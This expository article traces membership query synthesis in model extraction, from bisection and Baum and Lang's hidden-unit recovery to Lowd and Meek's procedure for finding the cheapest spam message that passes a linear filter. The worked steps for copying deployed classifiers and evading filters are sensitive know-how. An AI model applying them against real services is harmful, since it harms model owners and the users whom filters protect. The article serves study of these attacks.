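# Membership query synthesis in model extraction: finding a classifier's decision boundary by binary search and generating new samples beside it

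## Queries, labels and decision boundaries

Model extraction, also called model stealing, is an attack in which someone who can only send inputs to a machine-learning model and read its outputs builds a copy of it. One way to choose the inputs is membership query synthesis, in which the attacker makes them up. When the model is a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, the most useful inputs tend to lie close to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Binary search can find points near this boundary with few queries. Learning theorists were studying membership queries in the 1980s as a way for a learner to question a teacher, and they were later used against deployed models.

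A classifier is a function f that takes a feature vector x, a list of d numbers describing one case, and returns a label from a fixed set of classes. For a spam filter, the numbers might be counts of words in a message; for an image classifier, they are usually pixel values. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. With two features, it is the line or curve that separates the regions of the plane assigned to different classes.

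The simplest boundary is flat. A halfspace is a classifier with two classes and the rule

f(x) = sign(⟨w, x⟩ + b),

where ⟨w, x⟩ stands for w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. The label is +1 if the total is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. The boundary consists of every x for which the total is exactly zero: a point if d = 1, a line if d = 2, a plane if d = 3. The vector w is the normal vector. It sits at right angles to the boundary and so fixes the boundary's orientation, while b slides the boundary back and forth without turning it. Doubling both w and b changes no label, so by convention w has length 1. Deep networks have boundaries that bend, but a small enough patch of one often looks nearly flat, which is why the halfspace keeps turning up in work on much larger models.

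### A victim behind a query interface

The victim is the classifier that the attacker wants to copy. Its owner keeps it on a server and lets users submit inputs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft that work this way and typically charge per query. The copy is the model that the attacker builds from the victim's answers. Many papers call the victim the "target" and the copy the "substitute" or "surrogate". An oracle is any source that supplies a label on request, such as a person, a laboratory experiment or, in an attack, the victim.

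The number of queries needed for extraction depends on how much the oracle reveals in each answer. Many services return a confidence score with the label. For logistic regression, a common linear classifier, the score is 1/(1 + e^−(⟨w, x⟩ + b)), and inverting that formula gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknown numbers in w and b. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out that d + 1 random queries are then enough to solve for all of them without a search. A hard label gives only the predicted class, so it reveals which side of the boundary an input lies on but not how far away the boundary is. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that scores carry more information per query, so extraction from labels alone remains possible but may need a larger query budget.

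Researchers still test attacks under the hard-label restriction. In *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, Moshruba and Parsa (2026) give the attacker only the top label, ten starting images per class and 102,400 queries, with no knowledge of the victim's architecture or parameters. How practical that budget is depends on the price of queries. In 2016 Google's minimum charge for queries to a customer's model was $0.50 per 1,000, according to Tramèr and colleagues. Google Cloud's *Vision API Product Search pricing* lists $4.50 per 1,000 image predictions after a free first thousand, so the whole budget would cost about $456. That is little compared with the cost of training a large model, but an attack needing a hundred times as many queries would start to look unattractive.

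*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) defines model extraction as an experiment. The attacker knows what family of models the victim belongs to (say, halfspaces in d dimensions), sends it at most q inputs, receives a hard label for each and produces a copy. The attack succeeds if the copy's error is at most ε, a threshold set in advance. It counts as an extraction attack on the family if it succeeds with at least a stated probability for every possible victim in the family. The definition applies equally to an ordinary learner with a cooperative teacher.

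### What the copy is for

The most obvious motive for making a good copy of a model is to stop paying for queries and avoid the expense of collecting data and training. Tramèr and colleagues add two other motives. Someone who wants to get spam or malware past a filter can search a copy at leisure for inputs that it lets through. A copy can also leak information about the victim's training data, because many privacy attacks work better when the attacker can see the model's internals. The US standards agency NIST (2025) likewise treats extraction as often a step toward other attacks.

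The attacker's motive determines what counts as a good copy. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish accuracy, which measures whether the copy gives the right answer, from fidelity, which measures whether it gives the same answer as the victim model. The two goals conflict wherever the victim is wrong. Someone who wants a free spam filter would prefer a copy that corrects the victim's mistakes, but a spammer needs one that repeats them, because those mistakes let spam through.

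The usual measure of fidelity is agreement, the share of test inputs on which the victim and the copy return the same label. Agreement depends heavily on the inputs tested. In one of Moshruba and Parsa's attacks on a conventional image network, the copy matched the victim on 96.1% of held-out handwritten digits but on only 60.0% of images made of random noise. With small colour photographs instead of digits, agreement was 24.4% on real photographs and 65.4% on noise. Noise images are off-distribution inputs, unlike anything the victim is meant to handle, and agreement on them is evidently a poor guide to agreement on real data.

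For halfspaces, geometric error compares the copy with the victim without a test set. It is the distance ‖w* − w‖ between the victim's unit normal vector w* and the copy's unit normal vector w. It is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. For small angles it nearly equals the angle between them in radians, so a geometric error of 0.001 is a tilt of about 0.06 degrees. If both boundaries pass through the origin and the inputs are spread evenly in every direction, a copy with that error disagrees with the victim on roughly one input in 3,100. Geometric error does not include the offset b, so the attacker has to check b separately when the boundary might not pass through the origin.

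### Three sources of queries

The term "membership query" comes from learning theory. Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) describes a learner that tries to identify an unknown set by asking an oracle whether particular items belong to it. In her example, the set contains every pair of poker hands in which the first beats the second. The learner names a pair of hands, and the oracle answers yes or no. For a classifier, a membership query is a request for the label of one input that the learner chooses. Membership queries are unrelated to membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Angluin also studied equivalence queries, in which the learner proposes a description of the whole set and the oracle either accepts it or gives a counterexample. Equivalence queries would be very useful to an attacker, but Chandrasekaran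 and colleagues found no commercial prediction service that supports them.

*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes three ways for a learner to obtain the inputs it queries. In query synthesis, the learner constructs the input itself, and the result need not resemble anything found in nature. In pool-based selection, it ranks a collection of real unlabelled inputs by how informative their labels are likely to be, then queries the highest-ranked ones. In stream-based selection, real inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner must decide immediately whether to query each one. *Active learning for data streams* (Cacciarelli and Kulahci, 2023) compares this to a manager having to accept or reject each job applicant before meeting the next.

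A toy example from Settles shows how choosing which points to label can improve a classifier's accuracy. The data are 400 points in the plane, drawn from two overlapping clouds, one per class. A linear classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen labels reached 70% accuracy. It reached 90% when the 30 labels were for the points the current classifier was least certain about, which are those nearest its boundary. Most of the random labels had gone to points deep inside one of the clouds, where the class was never in doubt.

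Queries selected from real data always make sense, but synthesised ones can be gibberish, which is a serious problem if the oracle is a person. A deployed classifier, however, returns a label for any input in the right format. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore argue that synthesis is the natural model of extraction, since it assumes nothing about what data the attacker holds. This seems right for an attacker who starts with no data, but many attackers have some. Jagielski and colleagues observe that an attacker who wants free labels presumably has data to label, and their own attack on an image classifier drew its queries from a public collection of photographs. The particular strength of synthesis is that it can place a query exactly where it is needed, which is easiest to see on a line.

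### One dimension

Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the victim returns −1 below some threshold and +1 from the threshold upward. The attacker knows this but doesn't know that the threshold is 0.637. The attacker queries 0.5 and gets −1, so the threshold lies in the upper half. The attacker then queries the midpoint of the remaining interval, 0.75, and gets +1, then queries 0.625 and gets −1. This method is called bisection, and each answer halves the remaining interval. After ten queries, the interval runs from 0.6367 to 0.6377, a width of 1/1024, or about 0.001. Ten more queries would narrow it to about a millionth.

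No other scheme can guarantee a narrower interval than binary search with the same number of queries. A hard label with two possible values is one bit, so ten labels have at most 1,024 possible combinations and can divide the interval into at most 1,024 pieces.

If the attacker cannot choose the inputs and they fall uniformly at random over the interval, only the closest labelled input on each side of the threshold matters. With m inputs, each of these is on average about 1/m from the threshold, so the gap between them is about 2/m. Reducing the gap to 0.001 takes around 2,000 labels. In general, an error of ε requires on the order of 1/ε labels with random inputs and log₂(1/ε) with bisection. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives a larger example, in which random sampling needs a million labels and binary search needs about 20.

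Dasgupta's version is pool-based. The learner draws a million unlabelled points, sorts them, and runs the binary search over the sorted list. It needs few labels only because unlabelled points are plentiful, and it cannot locate the boundary more finely than the spacing between neighbouring points in the pool. A learner that synthesises its queries needs no pool, and its resolution is limited only by numerical precision. Both versions assume that the oracle never errs. A single wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half, and plain bisection cannot recover.

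Finding a threshold in one dimension is easy because the candidates are ordered, so a query in the middle of the remaining interval rules out half of them whatever the answer. Other query learning problems can take far more queries. Angluin considered an unknown set that contains exactly one of the 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits. Each "no" eliminates only one string, so the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries. For n = 10, that is 1,023 queries to identify one of 1,024 strings, while binary search needs only ten to find one of 1,024 threshold positions.

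### What a second dimension adds

Bisection works in any number of dimensions. If two inputs u and v have different labels (an opposite pair), the label changes somewhere on the line segment u + t(v − u), where t runs from 0 to 1, and the search over t is the same as before. The segment crosses a flat boundary exactly once but may cross a curved one several times, in which case bisection still converges to one of the crossings.

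Binary search finds only one point of the boundary, and in the plane the boundary is a line. Suppose the victim is a halfspace with w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −0.5. The corner (0, 0) gets the label −1 and the corner (1, 1) gets +1, and bisection along the diagonal finds the crossing near (0.357, 0.357). But a vertical or horizontal boundary through that point would produce the same labels along the diagonal. More queries on the diagonal would locate the crossing more precisely but would not reveal the boundary's orientation. In one dimension, the only counterpart to orientation is which side is positive.

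To find the boundary's orientation, the attacker must search off the diagonal. The corner (1, 0) has the label +1, and a second bisection along the bottom edge finds a crossing near (0.833, 0). The line through the two crossings has the correct normal vector, (0.6, 0.8). This takes 23 queries in total, three for the corners and ten for each search. Since each crossing is uncertain by well under a thousandth and the two are about 0.6 apart, the estimated orientation is off by at most about 0.002 radians. If the crossings were only 0.01 apart, the same uncertainty could tilt the line by nearly seven degrees. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on where the attacker looks for the next boundary point as well as on the precision of each search.

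Binary search needs two inputs with opposite labels, and these can be hard to find. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* describes a case in which finding them is the whole difficulty. All the data lie on a circle, and the boundary cuts off a thin slice that holds a fraction ε of them. Every label is the same until a query lands in the slice, which could be anywhere, so the learner may need on the order of 1/ε labels however carefully it picks from the data. An attacker who synthesises inputs can query points off the circle. At a distance of ten radii from the centre, the same straight boundary divides the directions almost evenly, so two points on opposite sides of the centre get different labels about 94% of the time. This method depends on the interface accepting inputs so far from the data and on the boundary staying straight out there, which is guaranteed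 for a halfspace but for few other classifiers.

With d features, a flat boundary has d unknowns (d − 1 for its orientation and one for its offset), so d well-spread boundary points determine it. Finding each point takes roughly log₂(1/ε) queries, for a total of order d·log(1/ε). Learners that take random labelled inputs need many more labels. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) cites a lower bound of order d/ε for them, which holds even when the data are spread uniformly. For 100 features and an error of 0.001, ignoring constants, this means about 1,000 queries with binary search and 100,000 labels with random inputs.

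## 1988 to 1995: bisection learns a network, and human labellers cannot answer

Angluin's 1988 learner must identify an unknown set exactly, using only the answers to its queries. Leslie Valiant had set a looser goal in 1984. *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) describes Valiant's learner as using both random labelled examples and membership queries. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it produces a classifier that errs on less than a fraction ε of future examples. It must do so for any distribution of examples, in a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Theorists call this "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning.

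Queries help a great deal with some problems. Eisenberg (1992), in *On the Sample Complexity of Pac-learning using Random and Chosen Examples*, gives the example of regular languages, the sets of strings that a finite-state machine can recognise. A learner with queries can identify these sets exactly in polynomial time, but if certain ciphers are secure, no efficient algorithm can PAC-learn them from random examples alone.

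In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that finding weights to fit a set of labelled examples is NP-hard even for a network with two hidden units, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. The examples show the network's final output but not which hidden unit was responsible for it. *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Learning Neural Nets* (Baum, 1990) used membership queries to get around this difficulty for networks with two hidden units, and described a more powerful algorithm for four. *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries* (Baum, 1991) contains the proof for up to four. *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, which Baum and Lang presented at the NIPS conference in 1990, tried the method on much larger networks.

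### Solving for one hidden unit

The networks have n inputs, k hidden units and one output unit. Each hidden unit is a halfspace, which outputs 1 if ⟨w, x⟩ is at least a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. The output unit is another halfspace, which takes the k hidden units' bits as input. The label therefore depends on x only through those bits, and a bit can change only where x crosses the flat boundary of its hidden unit, called a "hidden plane" here. So the network's decision boundary is made up of pieces of hidden planes, and every boundary point that bisection finds lies on one of them.

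Baum and Lang's procedure uses this to recover the hidden units one at a time:

1. The learner takes an opposite pair from its training examples. At least one hidden plane must cross the segment between them, since otherwise all k bits, and hence the label, would be the same at both ends.
2. It bisects the segment. After b queries it knows the position of a boundary point p₀ to b binary digits.
3. It adds a small vector to p₀ and searches for the boundary again near the new position, which gives a second point p₁ on the same plane. This search is slightly more complicated than plain bisection, because the learner starts from a single point and needs another nearby with the opposite label. It repeats the step with other small vectors until it has n points.
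4. It solves the n equations ⟨w, pᵢ⟩ = θ. Multiplying w and θ by the same positive number changes nothing, so the learner can set θ = 1 if the plane misses the origin. That leaves n equations in the n unknown numbers in w.
5. It goes back to the first step with a different opposite pair, looking for another hidden plane.

For example, the fourth step can use the two crossings found earlier for the halfspace in the plane, (0.357, 0.357) and (0.833, 0). With θ = 1, the equations are 0.357w₁ + 0.357w₂ = 1 and 0.833w₁ = 1, and their solution is approximately w = (1.2, 1.6). Dividing w and θ by 2 makes w length 1 and gives the original halfspace, with w = (0.6, 0.8) and θ = 0.5.

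Each plane requires n points and each point takes about b queries, so the learner needs roughly n × b queries per plane. With 200 inputs and 20 queries per point, that is 4,000 queries. The actual number is somewhat higher, because the learner also has to find the neighbour with the opposite label in the third step and check that all n points lie on the same plane. Baum's 1991 paper describes a way to do this check.

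The check matters because other hidden planes may be close by. If one of the small vectors moves the search onto a different plane, the equations mix points from two planes and the solution describes neither. Shorter vectors make this less likely but bring the points closer together, which makes the estimated orientation more sensitive to errors in their positions. Reducing the spacing from 0.6 to 0.01 makes it 60 times more sensitive, but each extra query halves the error in a point's position, so six more queries per point make up for it. This works only if the oracle still answers correctly very close to the boundary.

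Once the learner has the hidden units, the rest is easier. It passes each training example through them to get a string of k bits, then needs a halfspace that separates the positive strings from the negative ones, which linear programming can find efficiently if one exists.

### Random networks, parity and spirals

Baum and Lang first tested the method on randomly generated networks. Their baseline was backpropagation, the standard method of training a network, which gradually adjusts all the weights to reduce the error on the examples. On a target with 20 inputs and 20 hidden units, backpropagation reached 97% accuracy in less than a day. On two larger targets, one with 100 inputs and 50 hidden units and the other with 200 inputs and 30 hidden units, it ran for 150 hours and got stuck at weights that fitted only 90% of the training data. The query method learned either of the larger targets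 to 99% accuracy in 1.5 hours.

They then tried a larger network, with 200 inputs and 200 hidden units. In each of five trials, they found at least 197 of the 200 planes by searching between 10,000 pairs of training examples. With a few planes missing, no choice of output weights would fit the data perfectly, but approximate weights still gave at least 98% accuracy.

These comparisons are uneven because the query method had an oracle as well as examples, while backpropagation had only examples. The running times also don't show how many queries the oracle had to answer. If each boundary point takes 20 queries, then 10,000 pairs need 200,000 queries for their first points, and completing 197 planes needs nearly 800,000 more. A program can easily answer a million queries, but a person taking five seconds over each would need about 174 eight-hour days.

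The second test was parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Parity is defined only for strings of zeros and ones, but bisection also needs labels for the points in between, so Baum and Lang had to invent them. They used a known network for parity whose hidden planes are all parallel, with thresholds at ½, 1½, 2½ and so on. An input whose coordinates add up to between 2½ and 3½, for example, counts as having three ones and is labelled "odd".

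On strings of 200 bits, a search between 30,000 random pairs found only 46 of the 200 planes, yet the resulting network was 99.7% accurate. The search found the planes with thresholds near 100. A random string has 100 ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, so about 99.9% of strings have between 77 and 123 ones. Forty-six consecutive planes are enough to tell all of those counts apart. The missing planes matter only for strings with very many or very few ones, which are very rare among random test strings.

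More generally, if a plane is hard to find because few training examples lie near it, few test examples from the same distribution will lie near it either, so missing it should cause few test errors. This doesn't hold for inputs from a different distribution. The parity network, for example, would do badly on strings made up mostly of zeros.

Planes can also go missing for a reason that has nothing to do with rarity. Several planes may cross the segment between an opposite pair, and bisection converges to just one of them. Baum and Lang point out that an adversary could design a network and a set of examples for which the searches keep returning the same planes, even after the learner has tried every pair. Baum's proof rules this out for networks with up to four hidden units, where the learner can always find enough planes to compute the function. Beyond four, the evidence that it finds most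 of them is experimental. (Attacks that recover the weights of much larger networks from labels alone came some three decades later.)

The last test used 194 points on two interlocking spirals in the plane, a standard difficult case at the time. Baum and Lang again had to supply an oracle by deciding how to label the space around the points. The boundary was curved, so there was no hidden plane to recover. Each search produced a tangent to the boundary, and since a curve has infinitely many tangents, the network could grow without limit. The basic method produced networks with 90 to 160 hidden units, which made 70 to 136 mistakes on 576 test points. Discarding units too similar to existing ones reduced both figures by about 40%. The best version first searched only between examples that no existing plane separated, then between misclassified examples and their neighbours with the other label.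 It averaged 54 hidden units and 29 mistakes, an error rate of 5%. Networks with 60 hidden units trained by backpropagation made 80 to 125 mistakes.

Baum and Lang concluded from these results that adjusting random initial weights was too weak a way to train networks, and that methods like theirs were essential to the future of the field. That prediction was wrong, since modern networks learn by adjusting random initial weights. But their method worked as they claimed for copying an existing network that answers every query.

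### People in the oracle's place

In all of these experiments the oracle was a program. Baum assumed in his 1991 paper that oracles would be available for most problems of interest, for instance "by appeal to a human expert". Lang and Baum tested this assumption in 1992 and reported the result in *Query learning can work poorly when a human oracle is used*.

The task, as Bary describes it, was to tell apart two handwritten digits, such as a 4 and a 7. The learner received one image of each and had to produce a halfspace, which the experimenters then tested on other images. Lang and Baum let people move through the space of images with a mouse and click on one that seemed to lie "right at the edge of recognizability", so that a single click replaced a whole binary search. They thought that flashing up one midpoint after another and having the person type a label for each would lead to too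 many errors.

They compared the result with five other methods. Three were ordinary learning algorithms (backpropagation, the perceptron algorithm and the simplex method) that received additional real images instead of human clicks, and all three did better than the query method. The fourth, which used no additional information, placed the boundary halfway between the two starting images, at right angles to the line joining them. It too did significantly better. Only the fifth, a randomly oriented boundary through the same midpoint, did worse.

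The fourth comparison is the most damaging because it shows that the learner would have done better using only the two images it started with, without people's answers to its queries. Beating a random orientation also means little. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random normal vector is nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates the two images, so a classifier based on it does little better than guessing.

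People struggled because the midpoint of two images averages them pixel by pixel. Halfway between a 5 and a 7, both digits appear on top of each other at half strength, rather than as one digit of intermediate shape. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, call the result a random-looking blur and report that people's responses were very inconsistent. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, write that many of the query images contained no recognisable character. Muslea, Minton and Knoblock (2011), in *Active Learning with Multiple Views*, describe a query as wasted when it shows a fusion of a 3 and a 5. These retellings suggest that people labelled images one by one, but the participants actually picked out the boundary image themselves. Either task is difficult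 because people learn to sort things that look like digits and have not learned which class a superposition of two digits belongs to.

Bisection makes this problem worse because it concentrates queries near the boundary, where people can't label the blends reliably. Suppose a person labels a blend reliably when one digit contributes at least 65% of it, and otherwise guesses. The first query is an even blend, so the person guesses. The second is a 75/25 blend, which they label correctly. The third, at 62.5%, is another guess, and so are most of the queries after it. Ten queries give the learner a boundary point to three decimal places, but the guesses could put that point almost anywhere in the middle 30% of the segment, and more queries don't correct the error.

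Errors of this size ruin the estimate of the boundary's orientation. If two crossings are 0.6 apart and each is off by 0.15 in opposite directions, the line through them tilts by about 27 degrees. If they are 0.01 apart, as they might be after a small step from p₀, the orientation is essentially random. The full method also needs as many boundary points as pixels, or 256 for a 16 by 16 image, and an error in any of them affects the solution. This probably explains why the boundary halfway between the two images performed best, because its orientation comes from two images whose labels are certain.

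According to Bary, many researchers concluded from the experiment that membership queries are not useful in practice. Bary thinks this goes too far, because finding the boundary between two digits is an unintuitive task and people might answer other kinds of question much better. Bary also objects that the query learner drew no random examples beyond its first two, although Valiant's model would have allowed it to. The first objection seems right, and later work on making synthesised queries readable follows from it. The second is weaker, since the boundary halfway between the images also used no further examples. The problem doesn't seem limited to handwriting either. Angluin and colleagues cite studies in cognitive psychology which found that people are generally inconsistent about where the precise boundary of a concept lies.

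### Theories of an oracle that errs

One response was to drop the theory's assumption of a perfect oracle. The easiest case is an oracle that makes independent mistakes, so that the same question can get a different answer the next time. Angluin and colleagues describe Yasubumi Sakakibara's 1991 proposal to repeat each query until the correct answer is clear. If each answer is wrong with probability 0.3, a majority vote over 21 answers is wrong less than 3% of the time. But bisection moves its queries toward the boundary, where a human's error rate approaches one half. At an error rate of 0.49, the same reliability requires more than 9,000 answers per query.

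Repeating a question doesn't help if the errors are persistent, meaning that the same question always gets the same answer. A person who sees a 7 in a blurry image may see one every time. Angluin and colleagues studied two oracles of this kind. One answers some queries with "I don't know" but is otherwise correct. The other gives wrong answers to some queries, and the learner can't tell which. In both cases an adversary chooses which inputs the oracle fails on, and L limits their total size. The learner's running time is allowed to grow polynomially with L.

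They also relaxed the definition of success for the oracle that can answer "I don't know". A classifier counts as correct if it is right on every input the oracle does label. If a person can't say whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, the classifier can give it any label. This is a sensible way to grade a digit recogniser, but it suits an attacker less well, because a deployed classifier labels every blur and a perfect copy would have to reproduce those labels.

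Angluin and colleagues found efficient algorithms for learning several classes of logical formula, and proved a general result for oracles that give wrong answers. The result covers any class of concepts that stays essentially the same when a finite list of exceptions is added to its members. If a learner with reliable membership and equivalence queries can learn such a class in polynomial time, so can a learner whose membership queries sometimes get wrong answers, because it can treat those answers as exceptions to the concept. But the equivalence queries must still get correct answers, and the running time is polynomial in L, which grows with the number of inputs the oracle gets wrong. This suits Lang and Baum's problem badly, because the blurred region between two digits contains an enormous number of images, and the running time could still be hopelessly long.

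In 1995, Avrim Blum, Prasad Chalasani, Sally Goldman and Donna Slonim studied a model closer to the digit experiment. The oracle is unreliable only near the boundary, where it may answer wrongly or give a "don't care" reply. They also assumed that no natural examples fall in this region. Under these conditions, they could still learn the intersection of two halfspaces by extending one of Baum's algorithms. The assumption about natural examples is important because it leaves an empty band between the two classes. The learner can put its boundary anywhere inside the band without making a mistake on real data, so it doesn't need to locate the true boundary precisely. The approach is plausible for well-written digits, but less so for classes that blend into each other.

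### Why PAC learning still needs random examples

Constructed queries have a further limit, even with a perfect oracle. *Information, prediction, and query by committee*, by Freund, Seung and colleagues, cites a 1990 result by Eisenberg and Rivest that, for many concept classes, such queries can't significantly reduce the number of examples PAC learning requires. Random examples show a learner which inputs are common in the data it will be judged on, as well as how they are labelled, and it can't learn which are common from inputs it makes up itself.

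This is consistent with the earlier finding that bisection needs about log₂(1/ε) labels where random sampling needs about 1/ε, because PAC learning has to work for every distribution of inputs. After ten queries, the learner in the earlier example has narrowed the threshold to between 0.6367 and 0.6377. If inputs are spread evenly, only one in a thousand falls in that gap. But 5% of future inputs could be exactly 0.6371. The queries so far don't determine the label of that value, and bisection doesn't single it out for a query. More bisection would narrow the gap, but those inputs could instead share a value inside the narrower gap.

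Eisenberg's proof turns this into a general argument. Because a learner sees only a finite number of inputs, an adversary can find a second concept so close to the true one that the learner will almost certainly never see an input on which they differ. The adversary then moves a fraction ε of the total probability onto one such input. The learner can't distinguish the two concepts unless a random example lands there, and m random examples all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m. Bringing this below δ takes about (1/ε)ln(1/δ) examples. If ε is 5%, the learner needs 59 random examples for 95% confidence, however many queries it makes. The argument covers halfspaces, thresholds and any other class in which every concept has others arbitrarily close to it.

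Real data rarely pile up in a gap a millionth wide, and Eisenberg also showed that bisection needs few queries when the learner can rule this out. A distribution is called smooth here if no region has a probability greater than s times its volume. Under such a distribution, bisection can learn a threshold between 0 and 1 to within error ε using only log₂(s/ε) queries. With evenly spread inputs (s = 1), an error of 0.001 takes ten queries, while a learner restricted to random examples needs at least about 750 to be 95% confident. The saving comes from combining smoothness with queries, since smoothness alone barely helps the random learner.

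Eisenberg extended the result to halfspaces on a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to n dimensions. The learner queries all n + 1 corners, bisects every edge whose ends have different labels, and outputs any flat boundary that passes through all the remaining short intervals. This takes at most n²(log₂(s/ε) + 4) queries. For evenly spread inputs in a triangle with sides of length 1 and an error of 0.001, the bound is about 61. The method finds boundary points on different edges, so unlike Baum and Lang's method, it needs no small steps around a single point.

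The worst case in Eisenberg's proof is artificial, but the underlying problem can arise with ordinary data. Freund and colleagues illustrate it with a game that has two separate thresholds. Each input consists of a number between 0 and 1 and an indication of which threshold applies, and both thresholds come up equally often. A learner that bisects only the first threshold gains the maximum of one bit from every query, but it learns nothing about half of the inputs. If it guesses the second threshold at random, its error never falls below about 17%. Alternating between the two thresholds would solve the problem in this game, but only because the learner knows that both kinds of input are equally common. An attacker who synthesises all of its queries may similarly use them to refine a part of the victim's boundary that real inputs never come near.

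### Selecting real inputs instead

Selecting queries from real data deals with both problems, because the inputs are recognisable and come from the right distribution. David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner proposed stream-based selection in 1990, and Freund and colleagues analysed a version of it called query by committee. For each input that arrives, the learner picks two classifiers at random from all those consistent with the labels so far, and queries the input's label only if the two disagree.

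In the game with two thresholds, this rule corrects the imbalance. The chance that the two classifiers disagree about an input is proportional to how uncertain its threshold still is. If the first threshold lies in an interval of width 0.01 while the second could still be anywhere, disagreements about the second are 100 times as common, so nearly all the queries concern the second. Freund and colleagues proved that for halfspaces and some other classes, under suitable assumptions about the distributions, the error falls exponentially with the number of labels, much as it does for bisection in one dimension.

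The method needs a large supply of unlabelled data. When a single threshold lies in an interval of width 0.001, the two classifiers disagree about only one input in 3,000, so the learner discards thousands of inputs for every label it requests. Freund and colleagues considered this reasonable in fields such as speech recognition, where recording is automatic but transcription requires expensive human work. Their proof also assumes that the labels contain no errors. Muslea and colleagues note that the method works only when the learner can feasibly sample at random from all the classifiers consistent with the labels.

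Pool-based selection avoids the sampling if the learner requests labels for the inputs its current classifier is least certain about, as in Settles's example with 400 points. Muslea and colleagues trace pool-based selection to 1994 work by David Lewis, William Gale and Jason Catlett. The learner needs only a classifier that gives a reasonable estimate of its confidence, such as logistic regression. The chosen inputs tend to lie near the current boundary, as they do in bisection, but the least certain image in a pool of handwritten digits is still one that a person wrote as a digit, and it usually has a correct label even when it is hard to read.

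## 2005 to 2016: query learning becomes an attack

Baum and Lang's bisection failed with human labellers, but it works on a deployed classifier, which labels even an image that blends a 5 and a 7. The label doesn't have to match what the image shows, because the attacker wants to learn how the classifier labels it.

The oracle's owner is now an opponent, who can charge for queries, limit their number or close suspicious accounts. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues note in *Classifier Evasion* that sending many queries takes resources and arouses suspicion. Attackers can spread their queries over several accounts or send them slowly, but this takes more effort. The number of queries therefore usually matters more than the computing time.

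### The cheapest message that gets past a filter

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered a spammer whose ideal message z doesn't get past a filter. The spammer wants the cheapest version that does, where the cost of sending x instead of z is

c₁|x₁ − z₁| + … + c_d|x_d − z_d|.

Each cᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. For example, removing the product's name from an advertisement would have a higher cost than removing most other words.

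This goal is easier than copying the filter, since the spammer only has to learn enough to find one good message. Unlike a PAC learner, the spammer doesn't have to do well on a distribution of future inputs, so Eisenberg's argument for random examples doesn't apply. Lowd and Meek call an attack efficient if the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features and with the number of digits needed to write down the filter's weights and the starting messages.

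The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks (a positive instance) and one that it lets through (a negative instance). Lowd and Meek consider this a mild assumption, which seems right for spam, since an obvious advertisement and an ordinary email will usually work. The two messages form an opposite pair, so the spammer can start bisecting immediately.

Some filters would still be very hard to evade. Suppose a filter blocks every message except two, and the spammer starts with the one that is less useful to them. Finding the other takes a lucky guess or an exhaustive search, as in Angluin's problem of finding one string among 2ⁿ. Lowd and Meek therefore concentrated on linear filters, a common kind of spam filter that blocks a message if ⟨w, x⟩ exceeds a threshold T.

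### Measuring weights with line searches

If the features can take any numerical value, the spammer can measure how strongly each one affects the filter's score ⟨w, x⟩:

1. The spammer takes the blocked message and changes its features one at a time to their values in the passing message. The label must change at some point, because the last step would produce the passing message itself. The messages just before and after the change are a "sign witness", an opposite pair that differs in only one feature, f. They show whether f has a positive or a negative weight. This step takes at most d queries.
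2. The spammer bisects between these two messages to find a passing message very close to the boundary. Only the ratios between weights matter, so the spammer can set the weight of f to 1 or −1.
3. The spammer changes f by one unit in the direction that lowers the score. The message's score is now almost exactly 1 below the threshold.
4. From this message, the spammer runs a line search on each other feature i. This means changing the feature by larger and larger amounts until the filter blocks the message, then bisecting to find the crossing. If the crossing is at a distance t, the weight of i has size 1/t.
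5. The spammer picks the feature with the largest ratio |wᵢ|/cᵢ and changes z along that feature alone until it gets through.

The earlier halfspace has w = (0.6, 0.8) and T = 0.5, so the filter blocks (1, 1) and passes (0, 0). Changing the first feature of (1, 1) to 0 gives (0, 1), which the filter still blocks. Changing the second to 0 as well gives (0, 0), which passes, so the second feature has a positive weight, which the spammer sets to 1. Bisection finds the boundary at (0, 0.625), and subtracting one unit from the second feature gives (0, −0.375). From there, the first feature has to rise to 1.333 before the filter blocks the message, so its weight is 1/1.333, or 0.75. The ratio of 0.75 to 1 matches the filter's own ratio of 0.6 to 0.8.

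Changing a single feature is enough in the last step because the cost and the score are both linear. If z is (1, 1), its score is 0.9 above the threshold. The spammer can bring it down to the threshold by lowering the second feature by 1.125 or the first by 1.5. If both features cost the same per unit, changing the second costs less, and combining the two changes costs an amount in between. If the second cost twice as much per unit, changing the first would cost less.

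Lowd and Meek proved that the resulting message has a cost at most 1 + ε times the minimum, for any small ε the spammer chooses. The proof allows an error factor of 1 + ε/4 in the weights and the same factor in the final line search. The number of queries per feature grows with log(1/ε), and features with small weights need more queries. If a feature's weight is a thousandth of f's, its crossing is 1,000 units away, which takes about ten doublings to reach. The spammer also needs a distance at which to give up, since a feature with zero weight has no crossing. The spammer can set this distance from the costs, because a crossing beyond it would mean the weight is too small for the feature to be a better choice than f.

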